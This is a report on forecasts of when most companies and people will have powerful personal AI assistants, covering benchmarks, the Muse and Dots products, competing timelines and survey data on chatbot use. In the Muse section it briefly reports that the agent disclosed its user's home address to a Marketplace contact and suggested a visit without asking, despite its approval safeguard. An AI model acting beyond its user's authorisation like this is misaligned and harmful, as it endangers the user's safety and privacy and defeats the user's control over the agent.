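# When most companies and people will have powerful personal AI assistants, and what this means for AI safety research

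## What a powerful personal AI assistant is, and what counts as having one

A powerful personal AI assistant is an AI system that completes demanding multi-step work, knows its user's circumstances and can act through the user's accounts, for example by answering mail or paying a bill. Meta and OpenAI both released early versions in September 2026. Nobody knows when most companies and people will have one, but a common rough estimate is in ten years. The estimate matters to safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, resist misuse and cause no large-scale harm, because some safety problems grow with the number of users and researchers have to decide what to work on first.

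Two people can both answer "ten years" and disagree about what will happen by then. One may mean that most adults in the United States could sign up for an assistant, while the other means that most of the world's firms will hand a large part of their work to one. So it makes sense to define the terms before debating the timeline.

### Chatbots and agents

All these products run on a general-purpose AI model, usually a large language model. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The resulting model can draft a lease, correct a spreadsheet formula or describe a photograph without a separate program for each job.

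A chatbot puts that model behind a text box. The user types, the model produces a reply, and the user decides what to do with it. An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. The model's output can include a request to use a tool, for example to open a web page, run code or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and passes the result back to the model, which then produces its next request. This repeats until the agent finishes the job or needs the user. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gives the example of a coworker's email. A chatbot can help word the reply, while an agent could, at least in theory, receive the email, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply.

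Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every evening is therefore a heavy user of AI who has no agent at all.

### How powerful is "powerful"?

This is the loosest word in the forecast, and the obvious way to tighten it is to borrow a measurement. The best-known candidate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers ask people with the relevant expertise to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and time them. AI models then attempt the same tasks. Models succeed at most of the short ones and fail more often as the tasks get longer, so the researchers fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's time horizon. In METR's original method the curve amounts to

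P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a skilled human, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off with length. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. This means the model has even odds of completing a task that would take a skilled person more than half a working day. It doesn't measure how long the model itself runs. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, a pace that would turn five hours into about forty within a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer and found some capabilities still improving exponentially in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving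 rapidly* (2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A 50% success rate is poor for an assistant, though. If we assume β = 1 for simplicity, a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks shorter than about 70 minutes, and 90% of the time only on tasks of about half an hour or less. Which of these lengths matters most to a user depends on how much checking they are willing to do.

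The other limitation is the choice of tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that the benchmark behind the famous chart covers software engineering, but people who share the chart tend to read it as a sign that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's November update does include work that calls for judgment, and the models did badly at it. METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this weakness to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Much of what a personal assistant does can't be checked this way, such as whether an email to an annoyed landlord struck the right tone.

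*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025, but that score is too old to describe the agents on sale now. The index is probably a more relevant measure of "powerful" than software tests are, since a paying client's standard is closer to what a user wants. But a freelance project has a brief and an end, and a client can hand it to a stranger. The index therefore doesn't measure whether an agent knows how the user's boss likes information presented, or whether it can look after someone's mailbox for six months without making a bad mistake.

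That last worry is about consistency, which *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs that have no steam rising from them or naming the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every try at all four variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

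Two features of the exam limit how much it shows about assistants. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one model in a test panel had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the error rates are higher than they would be on easy questions picked at random. Each question also takes a single reply, with no tools or chain of actions, whereas an agent's small error rates can compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step of a twenty-step errand right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all twenty right about 54% of the time. Real agents do better than this when they catch and fix their own mistakes, and worse when a mistake can't be undone, as with a sent email.

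A workable threshold for a powerful assistant is acceptable results on at least half of the jobs that would take a competent professional a full day at a computer, across ordinary office work and not only programming. On METR's software tasks, the best public models should have passed this threshold by now if time horizons have kept doubling every four months since the start of 2026. METR's November results suggest that they have not passed it on tasks that call for judgment, such as designing an evaluation. Whether powerful assistants already exist therefore depends mostly on which kind of work counts.

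The threshold for "powerful" should also be fixed. If "powerful" meant "as strong as the best model in existence", most people might never have a powerful assistant, because developers always have stronger models that they haven't released. With a fixed threshold, most people could eventually have one.

### What makes an assistant personal

A powerful personal AI assistant needs to remember what it learns about its user from one session to the next. It also needs access to the user's accounts, such as a mailbox or calendar, and permission to act in them instead of only suggesting actions. Muse and Dots meet all of these requirements, in somewhat different ways.

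Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, for adults in the United States. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a sealed-off computer on Meta's servers that holds the agent and the user's data, and people message it in a separate app or in WhatsApp. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, describes it as something like a remote computer that can control the user's email, calendar or health information on command. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for the user, and its tasks range from booking a trip to setting up a business, as Ortutay reports. It builds up memory by learning from its conversations, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*. Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, writes that Muse draws up a plan and carries it out once the user authorizes it, while a separate agent called Sentinel helps block anything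 the user has not approved.

These controls have already failed at least once. Muse told someone on Facebook Marketplace where its user lived and suggested a visit, without asking the user first, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). What an assistant can do also depends partly on whether other companies allow it on their sites. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent had failed to identify itself properly, and is working to keep out agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

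OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots. A dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and it can connect to more than 4,000 apps. At launch it ran on GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (Fried, 2026) reports that the user gives the dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone, and the dot then works in the background and gets in touch when it needs a decision. It can also start tasks unasked, but when it does research nobody requested, it has only read-only tools, so that research cannot send a message or change anything in an app. TechSpot reports that purchases need the user's approval and that users must change passwords themselves. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on December 2, a dot notices a price drop on a television the user bought weeks earlier, looks up the shop's price-match policy and starts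 a refund request once the user agrees.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes how the journalist Casey Newton tried a dot, one of these agents, on his own affairs. The agent turned down a radio appearance that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about vacation policy and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped fill in an insurance broker's document, which meant finding the lease, searching city websites and checking the budget.

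This is plainly a personal assistant, but it is less clear whether it is a powerful one. Most of those errands would take a competent human minutes, or perhaps an hour or two for the insurance form, which is well short of a full day's work. Muse and Dots look like strong evidence that AI assistants are now personal, and weaker evidence that they are powerful.

### What it means to have one

An accountant whose ChatGPT subscription includes a dot has access to the assistant from the day OpenAI switches it on, because she can get it and afford it, whether or not she ever uses it. She adopts it when she starts to use it, but a measure of adoption needs a stated test, since "used it in the past week" will produce a much lower count than "has ever tried it". Intensity of use is how often she uses it, for how long, and for how much of her work. She relies on it if she cannot close the month's books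 when the service goes down, but not if she can easily do tasks such as sending the invoices herself.

Intensity and reliance usually rise together, but reliance can be high even when intensity is low. A shopkeeper whose agent spends ten minutes a year on his tax return may depend on the agent completely because he no longer knows how to do the return himself.

Access can also increase suddenly while nothing else changes. In September, companies on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan could try Dots only if an administrator enabled the beta. By December 2, OpenAI had turned Dots on by default for those customers. A count based on access would show a sharp increase in "companies with AI agents" around that date, even if no employee had yet asked a dot to do anything.

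### Most companies, most people

"Most companies" can reasonably be measured in at least two ways, by the share of firms that have an assistant or by the share of workers those firms employ. The two can differ widely because small firms are numerous and large firms employ a lot of people. In an economy with 90 firms of five employees each and 10 firms of 500, if only the large firms adopt an assistant, then 10% of firms have one, and those firms employ 92% of all workers. If only the small firms adopt one, the share of firms is 90% and the share of workers is 8%. The share of workers can also mislead, because it counts a firm's whole staff as soon as one department starts using the assistant. The number of workers who personally use it may be far smaller.

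The choice of population matters even more for individuals. Half of American adults is roughly 135 million people, while half of the world's adults is close to three billion. A product that launches in one rich country, as Muse did, could reach the first number and still be far short of the second.

Below, an unqualified "most people" means more than half of the world's adults, and "most companies" means more than half of firms with employees. Figures for a single country are evidence only about that country, and figures weighted by employment are evidence only about the workers they cover.

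### Awkward cases

A man whose phone came with a free chatbot that he has never opened should be counted in a forecast of how many people have access to a chatbot, but not in a forecast of how many use one.

Suppose three employees at a firm of forty pay for their own AI accounts and use them to write the firm's proposals. In a survey, the three would say they use AI at work every week, while the owner would say the firm uses no AI. Surveys of employees and surveys of managers can therefore disagree even when everyone answers honestly. It seems best to count the three as individual users and leave the firm out until it provides or approves an assistant for its own work. Before then, the firm has not connected its systems to an assistant, and nobody in charge has decided what the assistant may do.

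ClawBeat's *Full Guide to OpenAI dots* (2026) notes that connecting apps to a dot is optional at setup. A user who skips that step still gets an agent with its own browser and computer. The agent can compare flights, but it can't see from the user's calendar that the dates clash with a wedding, or send an apology from the user's address. It therefore falls short of a personal assistant under the definition above, and product statistics that count everyone who has set up a dot will include users like this.

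Finally, suppose a developer sells its strongest model only to organizations it has approved. Only the approved organizations that use the model count as having it. Most companies and people could still get powerful assistants, because the bar is fixed and a model can meet it without being the strongest available.

### A ladder of thresholds

"Having" an assistant can mean passing any of the thresholds below, each of which includes those before it. The forecast about powerful personal assistants concerns the fourth. Access is distinct from having at every level, since people may be able to reach a threshold but not do so. The figure of a quarter in the top threshold is arbitrary, but it is easier to measure in a survey than "a lot".

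| Threshold | A person reaches it when | A company reaches it when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can get a chatbot | They have a device, a connection and a chatbot they can afford | It could give its staff a chatbot at a price it can afford |
| 2. Uses a chatbot | They used one in the past week | Staff used one for its work in the past week, with its approval |
| 3. Uses a personal agent | They have connected at least one account, and the agent acted through it in the past week | It has connected an agent to its own systems, and the agent acted there in the past week |
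| 4. Uses a powerful personal agent | The agent in threshold 3 also clears the bar of day-long professional work, and they give it demanding jobs | The same holds for the company's agent |
| 5. Delegates much of its work to an agent | The agent does at least a quarter of their computer work, and a week without it would leave important work undone | The agent does at least a quarter of the company's computer work, and a week without it would disrupt the business |

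## The ten-year estimate and the forecasts that compete with it

The usual argument for ten years starts from the personal computer. Roughly 20 years passed between the time when computers became invaluable for most jobs and the time when most jobs involved one. AI has spread faster than computers did, so the argument halves the figure. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. AI assistants that can do demanding work exist, or soon will.
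2. AI spreads about twice as fast as the personal computer, which took some 20 years.
3. There will be enough computing power, at low enough prices, for most companies and people to run such assistants.
4. Regulation, and developers' decisions to withhold their strongest models, will not delay the spread beyond ten years.

If all four premises are true, most companies and most people will have a powerful assistant by about 2036, or a few years later if "soon" in the first premise takes longer than expected. The next four sections test the premises, beginning with how many people use AI assistants today.

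The ten-year figure depends on the second premise, where "twice as fast" is a rough guess. The same argument gives about 13 years if AI spreads one and a half times as fast as the computer, and just under 7 if it spreads three times as fast. The third and fourth premises only rule out delays, so they can't make the estimate shorter than ten years, but it gets longer if either of them fails. The argument is also easy to overrate because it needs all four premises to be true. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, independently of the others, should put only a 41% chance on all four.

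### Alexander's diffusion gap

The most explicit version comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He splits the future of AI into stages. The first ends when AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He gives a 25% chance that this happens by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

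Alexander calls the next stage the diffusion gap, the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. In that time somebody has to release the AI, regulators have to allow it, and companies have to set it up and train it for their own purposes. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than 3 years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than 10. He gives no 75% figure because he expects other changes, presumably including AI that outdoes the top human geniuses, to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

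He is open about how he arrived at ten years. Economists who study AI insist that diffusion is very hard, but AI has so far outpaced the personal computer in nearly every way. For example, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' revenue did at the same stage. Ten years is his "naive median estimate", which he chose partly to avoid too much criticism from the experts. The estimate is not independent evidence for the four-premise argument, because it rests on the same comparison with computers, with probabilities added.

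He expects a shorter gap mainly because AI can help to install itself. A company that adopted computers needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software, and many companies didn't want to hire all those people. AGI could do that work. A company could sign a contract today and have the AI start connecting itself to the company's systems tomorrow, and the AI could also plan how to train the staff.

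His main reason for expecting a longer gap is regulation, which accounts for much of the probability he gives to a gap of more than 3 years and almost all of the probability he gives to one of more than 10. But he doubts that regulators can hold AI back for very long. He estimates that they delayed the robotaxi company Waymo by only about five years. Many jobs need no government approval, and he expects AI's success in those jobs to win the argument for allowing it in others.

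Both reasons are weaker for personal assistants. Today's agents can run errands but are far from able to replace an IT department, so they will probably speed up their own adoption much less than AGI would. Regulation should also matter less, since nobody needs a license to let an agent book a hotel, though it would matter more for an agent that gives medical advice or moves large sums of money.

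Alexander says in a footnote that all of his odds assume no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research. Yet he puts about a 40% chance on the United States and China agreeing to a well-designed pause before AI becomes impossible for humans to stop, and he thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years. His overall median for AI doing half of knowledge work should therefore be later than the one he states. A pause would do less to delay the spread of assistants already on sale, because people could keep adopting existing models while nobody trained stronger ones.

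### Half of knowledge work is a different bar

Suppose every office worker at a firm hands half a day's work per week to an agent. Everyone there has an assistant, but AI does only about 10% of the work, far below the half of knowledge work that would mark the end of Alexander's ten-year gap. So if his estimate is right, most knowledge workers should have assistants well before the ten years are up.

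The comparison is less favorable for the world as a whole. Most adults are not knowledge workers, and AI could do half of all knowledge work while most farmers, cleaners and drivers had no personal agent. Alexander's condition requires AI to do much more work than "most people have an assistant" does, but it covers a narrower group, so either condition could be met first.

He also starts counting later, from AGI, meaning AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. That is a harder standard than the one for a powerful assistant, which has to manage only half of day-long office tasks. If assistants meet their standard years before AGI, they can start spreading years before the diffusion gap begins.

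### When the clock starts

Changing the start date can shift the forecast more than any argument about the speed of diffusion. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The experts gave this an 80% chance before 2100, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Their median date, if it does happen, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

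That is 16 years later than Alexander's median, but the definition is stricter. The AI must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question is also odd because it asks panelists to predict what a majority of panelists will agree on. The institute has already revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after readers found an error in how it had reported an earlier question framed in a similar way.

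Differences in definition have shifted forecasts by even more in other surveys. In a 2023 survey, AI scientists' median estimate was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labor. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models mostly drafted and people checked, uses this 69-year gap to show how much forecasts depend on the question. It separates three events that forecasters often treat as one: a capability existing inside a company, its adoption in widely used products, and measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

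People's expectations also depend on where they work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of Anthropic employees think AI could handle at least 80% of what their jobs involve today by 2030, but only 5% of US workers think so about their own jobs. Some of the gap may come from real differences between the jobs, since much of the work at an AI company is programming, which AI does unusually well. The rest is disagreement about the future, or a difference in how much the two groups know about it.

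The table shows what happens to "ten years" under four start dates.

| The clock starts when | Date | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 2032 |
| Meta and OpenAI release personal agents | September 2026 | 2036 |
| AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 (Alexander's median) | 2044 |
| Most of the institute's panel agree that AGI exists | 2050 (experts' median, if it happens before 2100) | 2060 |

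The earlier start dates suit lower thresholds. Ten years after ChatGPT's release is a sensible forecast of when most people will use a chatbot every week, whereas 2036 is a forecast about agents that act through people's accounts. Adoption also tends to be slower from an earlier start, because a weak product gives people less reason to adopt it and can't help them much with installing it. Ten years from September 2026 is therefore a bolder claim than ten years from AGI.

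The comparison with computers has the same problem. Alexander counts his 20 years from when computers became invaluable for most jobs, which was well after they first went on sale. The matching start date for AI is when assistants become invaluable for most jobs. That may have happened in programming, but it's hard to argue that it has in most occupations.

### Why the medians don't add up

The sum of two medians is the median of the total only in special cases. Adding Alexander's median diffusion gap to his median date for AGI gives 2044, but that may not be his median date for AI doing half of knowledge work.

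Suppose a project has two stages, each equally likely to take 1, 10 or 30 years. The median for each stage is 10 years, but the median for the whole project is 31 years. The project takes 20 years or less only if neither stage takes 30, which is true of four of the nine equally likely combinations.

Alexander's odds are lopsided in the same way. To see how much this matters, we can assume that each stage follows an exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times, with medians of 8 years for AGI (counting from 2026) and 10 years for the diffusion gap. If the stages are independent, the probability that they take more than t years together is

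P(T > t) = 5 · 2^(−t/10) − 4 · 2^(−t/8)

This falls to one half after about 22 years, which gives a median of 2048 instead of 2044. The exponential is only a rough fit, since it puts the 25th percentile of the diffusion gap at about 4 years, while Alexander puts it at 3. The independence assumption is also doubtful. If the time to AGI and the diffusion gap always fell at the same percentile of their distributions, so that slower progress always came with slower diffusion, the medians would add and 2044 would be correct.

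In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and more than half of all jobs are automated by the late 2030s. This is consistent with his medians, because when a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its most likely outcome comes earlier than its median. But a reader can get the late 2030s, 2044 or 2048 from the same set of opinions.

### Five years, according to Gates and Suleyman

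Technology executives have given some of the shortest forecasts. In September 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, said that everybody would have an AI personal assistant within five years. Bill Gates made a similar prediction that November (Taylor, 2023, *Bill Gates predicts everyone will have an AI-powered personal assistant*).

Gates was more careful than the headline, writing only that "anyone who's online will be able to have" such an assistant, which is a forecast about access. He expected most people to have to pay for their agent, but thought competition would make agents very inexpensive. His deadline is November 2028, and his forecast looks reasonably good so far. He imagined an agent that learns its user's habits, books restaurants and orders flowers for a friend who has had surgery, and Muse and Dots can already run errands like these. Companies still have to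 offer such agents worldwide at prices most internet users can afford, and Muse launched in only one country.

Suleyman's version is much harder to satisfy, because "everybody would have" one is a claim about adoption, and the deadline is September 2028. In January 2026, 28 months after that forecast, he again said five years, which moved the deadline to January 2031. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar pattern in AGI forecasts, which some research on a small dataset found tend to fall 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are made. One repeated forecast doesn't prove a habit, but it's a reason to read Suleyman's "five years" as "fairly soon".

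Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also used a range of 5 to 10 years, but he counts from the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. His 2024 essay is mostly about what such AI could achieve in that period, for example in medicine, and much less about how many people would have an assistant. It supports the ten-year estimate only indirectly, by suggesting that institutions could absorb very capable AI within a decade. That period may not have started either, depending on how strictly one reads "most fields".

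### Two scenarios written before the boom

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote a year-by-year story, "What 2026 Looks Like". In the story, the age of the AI assistant finally begins in 2026, and hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots. He discussed how its predictions turned out in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

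Kokotajlo correctly forecast the year in which assistants would arrive, as the launch of Muse and Dots showed. He thinks he slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through society, because by his count chatbots already had billions of users. He also correctly expected that AI would not boost economic growth by 2026. He overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories, and he expected far more AI propaganda than he can now find evidence of. He thought developers would get to agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead.

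This is an impressive record, although Kokotajlo graded his own predictions and told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. It is weaker evidence than it seems about when most people will have an assistant. He predicted when usable assistants would first appear and how many people would be using chatbots by then, and neither prediction required him to estimate how long assistants would then take to spread.

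In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, wrote a longer scenario that does cover how assistants spread. In it, assistants first answer questions, then handle small chores such as drafting emails and scheduling appointments. By the end of the 2020s, reliable assistants for simple tasks are as ordinary as Google was in 2022, although most users of AI tools are at least middle-class and many live in rich countries. Mass deployment comes in the 2030s, which is close to what the ten-year argument implies.

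Within months, in April 2023, Hobbhahn added that his timelines were too long and that he expected many of the developments he had placed in the 2030s to arrive before 2030. The original scenario has predicted the order of events well, and personal agents came out with more than three years of the decade left. The revised scenario is harder to fulfil because it requires something like mass deployment within the next few years. Some of its bolder predictions, such as an AI effectively running a company the size of Google, look unlikely to come true on time.

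### Decades: AI as a normal technology

The strongest case for a much longer wait comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI could transform the economy but expect this to take decades, because it depends on people and institutions, which change slowly however fast the models improve.

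They separate four steps that news about AI tends to merge. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people and firms start using the products, and firms then reorganize their work around them. A better model speeds up the first step and helps with the second, but it helps much less with the last two. A hospital, for example, might have to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and convince a regulator. The more damage an error could do, the longer an organization has reason to test before handing over the work.

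Electricity is the standard precedent. Sarma and colleagues, citing Narayanan and Kapoor, note that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. They add that the analogy has limits, because companies can deliver software over the internet almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and capable AI might help with its own deployment.

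These are good replies to the claim that AI will reach people slowly, but weaker replies to the claim that firms will reorganize slowly. Recent evidence fits the second claim rather well. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but the executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

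Firms in most of the countries covered forecast a fall in their adoption of generative AI, according to a November 2026 summary in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* American, British and German firms forecast the largest falls. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the growth in AI companies' revenue, and firms may be bad at predicting their own behavior. Still, the forecasts are some evidence against the view that all companies are rushing to adopt AI.

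Whether the estimate should be ten years or several decades therefore depends largely on what counts as "having" an assistant. If it means delegating a quarter or more of a company's computer work to the assistant, and reorganizing the company to do so, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies almost in full. If it means that a person regularly gives an agent demanding jobs, much less has to change. The person has to trust the agent with their email, but institutions such as hospitals don't have to reorganize. Several decades seems too long for that in rich countries, but the world's firms could quite possibly take that long to reach the most demanding threshold.

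### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is useful because it answers narrow questions whose answers people can check later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results, which covered 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The median expert expected people to use generative AI in 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. The median forecast for the share of adults using AI for companionship every day was 15% by 2030, up from about 6%, and 30% by 2040.

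The panel put the share of US work hours assisted by AI at 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market on the same question. If we extend these figures along an S-curve, with growth slowing as fewer hours are left to convert, the share reaches half in about 2035. This is close to the ten-year estimate, which comes from a different method. But the figures count an hour with a chatbot the same as an hour with an agent, and they cover only the United States.

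The share of work hours that involve AI can differ widely from the share of workers who use it. An 18% share of hours could mean that every American worker uses AI for 18% of their hours, or that 18% of workers use it constantly and the rest never do. The true pattern will lie between these extremes, so the forecast does not establish whether most workers will be using AI in 2030, let alone a powerful assistant.

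The prediction market's traders were a little more optimistic than the panel. Their odds imply a median of roughly 24% of work hours in 2030 and a 20% chance of an outcome outside the listed ranges, which stop at 50%. The market was small and used play money, so its odds deserve less weight than the panel's.

### Have forecasters been too cautious?

Many forecasts can't be scored. Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, collected experts' warnings that AI will be "significantly more influential" within ten years or less. This prediction is almost certainly true, and it's hard to think of an outcome that would prove it wrong.

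In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reviews the forecasts that can be scored and concludes that almost everyone expected too little progress. He finds that the general public and superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting geopolitical events, did worst. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months.

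Some forecasts fell far short of actual AI progress. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

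The Forecasting Research Institute's own update shows the same thing happening. In spring 2026 its experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The institute notes that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

The median forecasts for several benchmarks in 2025 were much more accurate than Todd's examples might suggest, though they still tended to underestimate progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, where the best model reached 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low.

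There is a strong case that forecasters have been too cautious about capability, which makes the first premise of the ten-year argument more likely. That lesson may not carry over to adoption, because revenue is a less reliable guide to how many people have assistants. Revenue is the number of customers times the average amount each spends, so if the number of customers doubles and each spends five times as much, revenue grows tenfold while adoption only doubles. Programmers and large companies can push revenue up very quickly without much change in how the median person lives.

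Todd's review includes one direct test of forecasts about AI use at work. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%, a level the panel's forecasts reached about a year later. Some of the error must have come from not knowing how much people were already using AI, because the panel made its forecasts in the second half of 2025. Kokotajlo also underestimated the number of chatbot users. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, as one would expect if use spreads quickly and reorganization takes longer.

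So it seems reasonable to move forecasts of ordinary AI use somewhat earlier and leave forecasts of deep delegation roughly where they are. If the panel's 2030 figure is too low by the same proportion as its 2025 figure, people will be using AI in about 26% of US work hours in 2030 instead of 18%. One comparison is weak evidence for this correction. The next check will come in 2027, for which the panel's median is 8% and Todd's forecast is 12%.

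## How many people use AI assistants now

More than half of American adults now use an AI chatbot in a typical week, but only a few percent have an agent that acts for them. Worldwide, most people don't yet use even a chatbot every week. The ten-year estimate depends on how quickly these numbers rise.

### Chatbot use in the United States

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked 5,119 adults whether they ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 49% said they do (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In August 2024, 33% said they had used one at some point. That earlier question also counted people who had tried a chatbot and given up, so the real increase is probably larger than 16 points.

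Other pollsters have asked about AI use in different ways. Ipsos (2026) published the March results of its poll series with the research group Epoch AI. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports on a poll for Elon University, and Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) draws on the firm's twice-monthly survey. YouGov asked whether people had used AI at all. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) summarizes a Census Bureau household survey. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming track generative AI use, and Flowstate Systems lists the figures from their tracker that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published in November 2025.

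| Survey | When | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, in USAFacts | June 16–25, 2025 | US adults | Someone in the household used AI in the past two months | 57% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Published November 2025 | Americans aged 18–64 | Uses generative AI, at work or elsewhere | 54.6% |
| YouGov | February 13–16, 2026 | US adults | Has used AI | 63% |
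| Gottfried and colleagues | February 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Ever uses a chatbot | 49% |
| Ipsos | March 3–6, 2026 | 2,021 US adults | Used an AI service in the past week | 50% |
| Rainie and Anderson | May 14–18, 2026 | 1,505 US adults | Used a large language model in the past week | 65% |
| Edison Research | May 2026 | US adults | Uses an AI chatbot weekly | 65% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the surveys ask and whom they include. The Census Bureau counts a person as a user if anyone in their home has used AI. If 35% of adults had used it, and each adult's use were independent of the other's, 58% of two-adult homes would contain a user. Bick, Blandin and Deming's tracker leaves out people over 64, who use chatbots least. If we include them at the 23% usage rate Pew found for that group, and assume they make up 23% of adults, the tracker's estimate falls from 54.6%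 to about 47%, close to Pew's overall figure.

Ipsos found that half of adults used AI in a single week in March, about the same as the 49% who ever use a chatbot. The weekly figure can be this high because Ipsos asked about AI services, which people can use without opening a chatbot. Of the respondents who had used Google Gemini, 47% had seen an AI-generated summary above their search results, while only 39% had gone to Gemini and typed a question. Pew asked about these summaries separately and found that 60% of adults read them.

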